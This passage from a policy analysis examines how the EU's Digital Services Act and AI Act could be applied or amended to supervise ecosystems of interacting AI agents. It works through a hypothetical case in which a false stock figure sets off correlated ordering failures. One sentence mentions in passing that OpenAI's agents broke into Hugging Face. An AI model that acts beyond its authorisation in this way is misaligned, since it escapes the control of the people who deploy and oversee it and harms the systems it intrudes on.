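Counting users could also miss most of the users in a market of agents, because the DSA's preamble allows providers to leave out automated users such as bots if they can do so without extra tracking. A retailer with 1,000 agents might count as one user, and company D's stock-and-price tool might have only a few hundred customers. The number of orders that depend on a service would be a better measure than the number of people who visit it.

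The risk assessment would be valuable because E could test its own marketplace by running a copy of its software and feeding a false stock figure to every kind of agent that trades there. E's mitigation measures could include a short pause when cancellations rise sharply, or a reserve of medical supplies for hospitals. E would control the software, so it could introduce either without asking the agents' makers.

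**Researchers' access** may be the feature most worth copying. With E's records, a university could estimate how strongly the agents' errors are correlated and whether this depends on the models they use. Researchers would need vetted access because little of what business agents do is publicly visible. The agents' instructions may contain trade secrets, so E would probably resist some requests, and the fine on X suggests that a right of access needs enforcing.

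**Audits** would need different skills, because reading E's policies and interviewing its staff would not reveal a loop between agents. The law could require auditors to rerun some of E's simulations with their own scenarios. It could also let the regulator choose the auditor, or at least reject a weak one.

**Crisis response** would come too late for a failure that develops in 30 minutes, because a board has to make a recommendation before the Commission can act. The Commission's record to November 2026 lists no use of this power. The power might help with a slower problem, such as a flaw that keeps disrupting medical deliveries for weeks, but a fast failure needs an automatic brake that E has already built and tested.

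A **supervisory fee** like the DSA's could help with the AI Office's shortage of staff. But the DSA ties the maximum fee to profit, so a company that grows quickly at a loss pays nothing, however much supervision it needs. A fee based on turnover would work better for supervising young AI companies. The Commission would also have to set the fee in the right legal form. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's first DSA fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong type of legal act.

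### When nobody runs the marketplace

The regime looks effective in Company E's case because the company sees every order and can change the software. In the original purchasing case, the agents deal with one another directly, and no company can do either.

A company's designation under the DSA does not extend to its customers. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* explains that businesses do not take on ChatGPT's status merely by using it or its API. If the Commission designated company A for its own agent, a retailer that built a buying agent on A's model would not be covered by that designation.

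The Commission could lower the threshold until all the companies qualified, but they would write separate assessments of the same ecosystem, with A examining its model and D its database. Each would have to guess what the others' agents do, and might fall back on general statements about the industry, as Temu did. Four honest audits could confirm that all four companies had followed their procedures without any of the reports identifying the loop.

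A yearly audit could also be a serious expense for a small company like start-up B, though it is a minor one for Google. If the duties made it safer to sell agents through company E than directly, they might push the market towards one dominant platform. That would make supervision easier, but many more businesses would depend on E, so a fault in its software could do more damage than D's false zero.

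### Is it worth copying?

The most common reason to doubt the DSA as a template is that "systemic risk" is vague. The DSA does not define the term, and *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* (Griffin, 2025) describes the risks in Articles 34 and 35 as a long list of broad and ambiguous topics. The AI Act does define it, but lawyers can disagree about whether the definition covers the purchasing case. Neither law requires that a risk spread from firm to firm, which is what makes a risk systemic in finance.

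Broad wording allowed the Commission to apply a 2022 law to a chatbot that did not exist when the law passed, but it also lets a company choose the version of a risk that is easiest to manage. Legislators could reduce this problem for agents by listing a few specific questions, such as how many agents would act on the same wrong figure, which tools have no substitute, and how quickly the operator can stop all transactions. A company can answer these with numbers, and an auditor can repeat the measurements.

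There is a good case for copying the DSA to regulate a dominant marketplace or agent platform. Its threshold does not depend on a model's capabilities, outsiders can examine the evidence, and the Commission has shown that it will fine companies for poor assessments. The weak audits and slow cases are reasons to improve the regime, and much of this could be done without new principles.

The yearly overview is probably the most useful part to copy for an open ecosystem. It could combine companies' answers to one factual question (which models and tools do their agents depend on?) instead of summarising their opinions about risk. With those answers, a supervisor could have found out, before the false zero, that hundreds of retailers in several countries relied on company D.

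## By which legal routes could the AI Act be extended to agent ecosystems?

Without new legislation, the Commission could make company A pay more attention to how agents on its model behave together, and it might bring company C's model into the top tier. The Commission could also reach start-up B's selling agent, and through that agent company D's tool, by adding a new high-risk use to the Act, though probably not before December 2027. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, could put a duty directly on D or on everyone in an agent ecosystem. Their last amendments, in July 2026, took eight months and mostly relaxed the Act.

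The table runs from the easiest route to the hardest. The times are estimates based on earlier measures.

| Route | Who decides | Who can block it | Likely time | What it could change in the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission, after involving the AI Board | Nobody, though the Court of Justice can reject the interpretation | 3 to 12 months | Whether A must assess a mistake that hundreds of agents make together |
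| Revised Code of Practice | Experts draft it; the Commission assesses it with the Board's opinion | Each provider can refuse to sign | About a year | Identifiers and group tests for agents on A's model |
| Technical standards | European standards organisations | Their national members, by voting against | Several years | How D marks missing figures, if D adopts the standard |
| Delegated acts on models | The Commission | Parliament or the Council | 9 to 18 months | A's documentation, and perhaps C's place outside the top tier |
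| Delegated act adding a high-risk use | The Commission | Parliament or the Council | 9 to 18 months, probably from December 2027 | B's agent and its contract with D |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Either institution | 8 months to more than 3 years | Any of the gaps |

### Guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act. It has already issued guidelines on banned practices, the definition of an AI system and, on 20 July 2026, transparency. The transparency guidelines, which the European Commission (2026) describes as practical help for authorities and companies, came out less than two weeks before the transparency duties began to apply. The July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models took about three months from public consultation to publication.

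The Commission could address the main dispute about company A by revising those 2025 guidelines to treat a risk as "specific" to high-impact capabilities if companies would not have trusted a weaker model with the same freedom. A would then have to assess what happens when hundreds of buying agents react to one false figure. The Commission could also use its unfinished guidance on serious incidents to explain how to judge causation when no single agent's actions changed the outcome.

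Guidelines do not bind the courts, so A could still argue for the stricter reading. They restrict the Commission, because EU judges expect it to follow its own guidelines or justify departing from them. Guidelines can only interpret the Act's wording, so they cannot make D's simple stock lookup count as an AI system.

The Commission can also be slow. In January 2026 it planned to develop guidance that year on a broad range of questions about high-risk systems, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). The incident guidance was apparently still a draft in early December.

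### A revised Code of Practice

A revision could turn the Code's optional examples for agents, such as identifiers and incident monitoring, into commitments. It could also require signatories to test groups of agents and to ask their largest customers which outside tools those agents use. With these changes, D could have seen that 300 of its callers ran on the same model, and A might have learned how many of its customers relied on D.

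Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code where appropriate, but there is no set date for them. The first version took nine months to draft. Any new commitment would have to implement the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so the Code could not cover B or D.

Providers can refuse to sign a code of practice, which gives the largest of them considerable influence over its text. The Digital Omnibus increased that influence. Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU, including for companies that had not signed. The European Parliament and Council of the EU removed this power on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

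As a fallback, the Commission can adopt common rules for Articles 53 and 55 under Article 56(9), which the Omnibus did not change. These rules would bind every model provider, and a committee of member states would have to vote on them. The AI Office would first have to find the Code inadequate, though most of the relevant providers have signed it.

### Technical standards

The Commission can ask the European standards organisations to write harmonised standards, which carry the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks. A standard for agents could specify how a data service marks a missing figure, how an agent identifies itself, and what its logs record. Even without a legal duty, D might adopt such a standard because its customers asked for it, and following it would have prevented the false zero.

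Writing standards for agents would probably take years. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU gave late standards as one reason for delaying the high-risk rules, and asked for further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. Work on agent standards would compete with work on both the late and the further standards for the same experts. Engineers employed by the companies concerned also do much of the work, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement in standard-setting could weaken the constraints on agents.

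### Delegated acts on models

A delegated act changes or adds to parts of the AI Act, so it binds everyone those parts cover. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either can block it within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs an absolute majority to object (361 of its 720 members). The Council needs a reinforced majority (at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population), so an act can pass even if many governments oppose it.

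The Commission holds most of these powers for five years from 1 August 2024, according to the consolidated text in Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*. The powers then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either institution can revoke them earlier. Three of these powers concern general-purpose models.

**Thresholds (Article 51(3)).** The Commission can change the compute threshold for the top tier and add benchmarks. C's model took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so a threshold of 3 × 10^24 would cover it. That threshold would also cover many models that have nothing to do with agents, and the reports on them would go to the same small safety team. The power also exists to keep thresholds in line with the state of the art, and because the most advanced models are moving ahead, this supports raising the threshold more than lowering it.

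**Designation criteria (Article 52(4)).** The Commission can amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" the criteria it uses to designate individual models. To cover open-weight models like C's, which may have no registered users, it could specify that a model's reach includes downloads or the estimated number of agents running on it. Adding a new criterion, such as how strongly a model's errors correlate with those of other models, would be legally riskier. Article 7 lets the Commission "add" high-risk uses, but Article 52(4) does not mention adding criteria, and a court might consider the difference deliberate.

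**Documentation (Article 53(5) and (6)).** Paragraph 5 covers methods of measurement, mainly for computing power and energy, and would help little here. Paragraph 6 is more useful because it lets the Commission amend the lists of what providers must document and tell downstream providers. The Commission could then require A to record which kinds of tools it tested its model with and how the model reacts to missing or implausible data. A customer that read this might add a check for sudden zeros. Providers of open-source models outside the top tier are exempt from both lists, so C would probably not have to record this information.

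Each of the three powers concerns one model at a time, so even if the Commission used them together, nobody would be obliged to find out that the buying agents, selling agents and D's tool formed a loop.

### A new high-risk use

Article 7 offers a less obvious but stronger route. It lets the Commission add a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, if that use falls within one of the annex's eight existing areas. The use must also pose at least as much risk as the systems already listed, as the legal database Better Regulation sets out.

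Suppose the Commission added "AI systems intended to allocate scarce medical supplies", either under critical infrastructure or under essential services. If B sold its agent for that purpose, several duties that are now out of reach would apply:

- B would have to make the agent resilient to errors such as a false zero, and report serious incidents.
- The wholesalers would have to keep logs and assign people to oversee the agent.
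- B and D would need a written agreement about D's tool under Article 25(4).
- A national authority investigating B's agent could use the 30-day procedure to get information about C's model from the AI Office.

The retailers' buying agents order ordinary shop supplies, so they would remain outside. That might not matter much, because in the invented replay of the purchasing failure, having B's agent reserve some stock for hospitals was enough to prevent almost all the shortages.

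B could reasonably object, however, that Annex III already includes systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first, and that a late box of gloves is rarely as dangerous as a wrong decision of that kind. The Commission would need evidence of serious harm, which it currently lacks. B could also rewrite its instructions to exclude medical supplies, though it might then lose customers.

Article 7 also does not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, because the Omnibus postponed the section of the Act that contains it. The Commission could prepare a draft before then but probably could not adopt it. Even after that date, the Commission cannot use Article 7 to create a new area, such as commerce between agents.

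### What a delegated act cannot do

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators give the Commission the power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. The legislators must decide the essential elements of an area themselves and define the aims, content, scope and duration of each delegation.

The Treaty does not list what is essential, but the EU courts have given some guidance. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrolling sea borders that the Council had adopted to supplement the EU's border code. The rules let guards stop and search ships, and the Court held that such powers involve political choices that the legislature must make. An essential element can also be much narrower. EU law required energy labels to show what an appliance consumed "during use", and in 2013 the Commission adopted a delegated act under which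 vacuum cleaners were tested with empty dust containers. The manufacturer Dyson challenged the act, and in 2018 the General Court annulled it for disregarding an essential element of the law.

The Dyson case shows the risk of stretching the existing delegations. The definition of systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities, and a court could easily regard that requirement as essential. If the Commission lowered the compute threshold so far that it covered plainly ordinary models, their providers could argue that the Commission had removed the requirement through a technical change. A successful challenge might take several years, during which nobody would know whether the rule was valid.

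Applied to agent ecosystems, the test gives fairly clear answers at the extremes:

| Measure | Could the Commission adopt it by delegated act? |
|---|---|
| A must document the kinds of tools it tested its model with | Yes, probably |
| The criterion on a model's reach includes downloads and running agents | Yes, probably |
| A must find out which tools each customer's agents use | Doubtful; it would indirectly burden customers whom the chapter on models does not cover |
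| D must mark missing figures and report outages | No |
| Every company in an agent ecosystem must report its dependencies and help to test the whole | No |

No article of the Act delegates the power to create a duty on D, so the duty fails before Article 290 needs to be considered. D is also outside the list of companies to which the Act applies. To include it, someone would have to decide whether an AI regulator should supervise ordinary databases, what size of company to exempt, and who pays. These are political choices that affect the freedom to run a business.

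"Ecosystem" duties would exceed this limit by even more. Besides choosing which companies to include, the Commission would have to create a supervisor with power over all of them and a rule for sharing blame. Putting the same duties in an annex as "documentation" would not help, because the courts would look at their effect.

Legislators could still leave some details to the Commission within this limit. They could write the basic duty into the Act, for example that suppliers of tools on which very many agents depend must announce errors, and let the Commission set and update by delegated act how many agents count as "very many". The rules for the top tier of models already work this way. The Act sets the duties, and the Commission can change the compute threshold.

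### The reviews in Article 112

*Article 112* of the Act sets deadlines for the European Commission to reconsider these questions, but the Commission can act earlier.

| Deadline | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the list of high-risk uses or the banned practices |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers, competences and resources, and whether to upgrade it |
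| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to extend or add areas of high-risk use, change the transparency rules, or improve supervision |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked, and again whether an agency is needed |

The 2028 reviews suit agent ecosystems best, because one could lead to a proposal for a new area of high-risk use and another to a proposal for power over companies like B and D. However, a review does not itself change the law, since the Commission is required to propose amendments only "if necessary" or "where appropriate", and Parliament and the Council can reject them.

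The European elections in June 2029 also complicate the timing. If the Commission finished its evaluation in August 2028 and published a proposal early in 2029, Parliament would have only a few months to work on it before the elections. A new Parliament and a new Commission would then take over the proposal. If the amendment took as long as the original Act, it would enter into force in 2032.

Article 112(10) requires the Commission to propose amendments to the AI Act if necessary, taking into account developments in technology and effects on health and safety. It sets no date, so the Commission could use it at any time. A serious failure involving several companies' agents would justify doing so.

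### The precedent of the Digital Omnibus

Amending the Act is the only route that could close every gap. The Commission has to propose the amendment, which Parliament and the Council can then change. In the Council, 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must agree. Four governments can block a proposal if their countries have more than 35 per cent of that population.

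The Digital Omnibus shows how quickly the AI Act can be amended. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the law on 29 June. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force three days later. The process took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with almost 1,200 for the original Act.

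The legislators had a strong reason to hurry, because the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply on 2 August, before the standards or many of the national authorities were ready. The legislators were also mostly giving companies more time, which provokes less opposition than imposing new duties. A proposal for agent ecosystems would have neither advantage, so it would probably take at least eight months.

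Most of the law relaxes the Act's requirements. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system, and the Act no longer applies directly to most AI in machinery. Companies now have to support their staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it. The European Commission had presented its proposal for the law as part of a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation" of the Act.

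The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. It banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, a ban the Commission had not originally proposed. Legislators can evidently add a new rule within months when the harm is obvious and few people will defend the practice. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and stronger powers over them, though governments were cautious about this. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that a first draft in the Council had required the Office to open proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion, but the next draft only allowed it to do so.

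The treatment of tool suppliers is the most revealing detail for the purchasing case. The legislators rewrote Article 25(4), which covers contracts with companies like D, and added a fine for breaching it, but they still limited it to suppliers of high-risk systems. The definition of systemic risk also stayed the same. Both provisions were open to change, yet nobody succeeded in extending the Act to ordinary commercial agents. However, Parliament and the Council voted before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they might vote differently now.

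### What is under way for agents

The European Commission does not currently think that agents need their own category. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient to cover them. It calls this thinking "only preliminary" and adds that the AI Office will consider developing strategies for the risks of agents if necessary. The Office has also invited bids for technical work on AI safety, including one contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents. The Advisory Forum's discussion of agents in November may lead to formal advice.

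The Act now mentions "Agentic AI", though with very little effect. The Omnibus added a list of codes that show which kinds of AI a certification body is competent to assess, and one code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The Commission can amend the list by delegated act, so it could give agents their own code. That would help a company find a qualified assessor but would not create any duties for the company.

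The European Parliament's latest formal position on the Act is *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), its June vote on the Omnibus. The law that followed contains no separate duties for agents. The two members who support the open letter to the European Council are mainly asking for full use of the existing powers rather than for new ones.

Pressure for further regulation comes mainly from advisers and academics. On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the Commission, published a joint statement with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and that regulation should evolve in step with the technology.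 They say that highly autonomous deployments and those that are difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards, while lower-risk uses can progress faster. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, and to learn from near misses as well as accidents.

These recommendations fit agents well, and the one on near misses would help with failures that look like ordinary late deliveries. But the statement is mainly a defence of the existing law against weakening and a call for the EU to enforce it. It offers general support for extending the Act to ecosystems but no design for doing so. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude more directly that policymakers will have to change course "soon" to govern the next generation of AI.

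Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called in September for pacing the development of the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other countries. Her call differs in tone from the Omnibus but again concerns individual models, and slower development at A would not have corrected D's figure.

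### The case for waiting

Opponents of an extension can point out that the present rules have barely been tested. The Commission has had its enforcement powers over model providers for only four months, and the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. No court has ruled on what makes a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Legislators who acted now might fill a gap that the courts would have closed anyway, or write definitions that make little sense once agents work differently.

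The cost to small companies is also a serious concern. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU, complying with the Act has already proved more burdensome than expected, and most EU companies are small or medium-sized. If each of the 300 retailers needed ten hours a year to list the models and tools its agents use, this one small market would spend 3,000 hours a year on lists that would go out of date whenever an agent found a new tool. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily, so the duty might strengthen the firms on which everybody already depends. European start-ups would also face this duty from their first customer, while an American competitor could grow at home before dealing with it.

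Other laws may achieve part of the same aim. D might mark its missing figures to avoid paying damages under the new product liability rules. If contracts and liability work, a new class of duties would add paperwork without improving safety.

These arguments are strong against broad duties for every company that uses an agent, but weaker against collecting facts, because the lack of evidence is one reason nobody can tell whether the present rules are enough. Waiting for a court will not supply that evidence, since a judge can only rule on a failure that somebody has noticed and traced to its causes. The Office could use its planned work on evaluating agents to test groups of agents that run on different companies' models and share a faulty tool, and publish the results. If the agents coped well, the case for new duties would be much weaker. If they failed as they do in the purchasing case,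 the Commission would have the evidence of harm that both Article 7 and a proposal for new legislation require.
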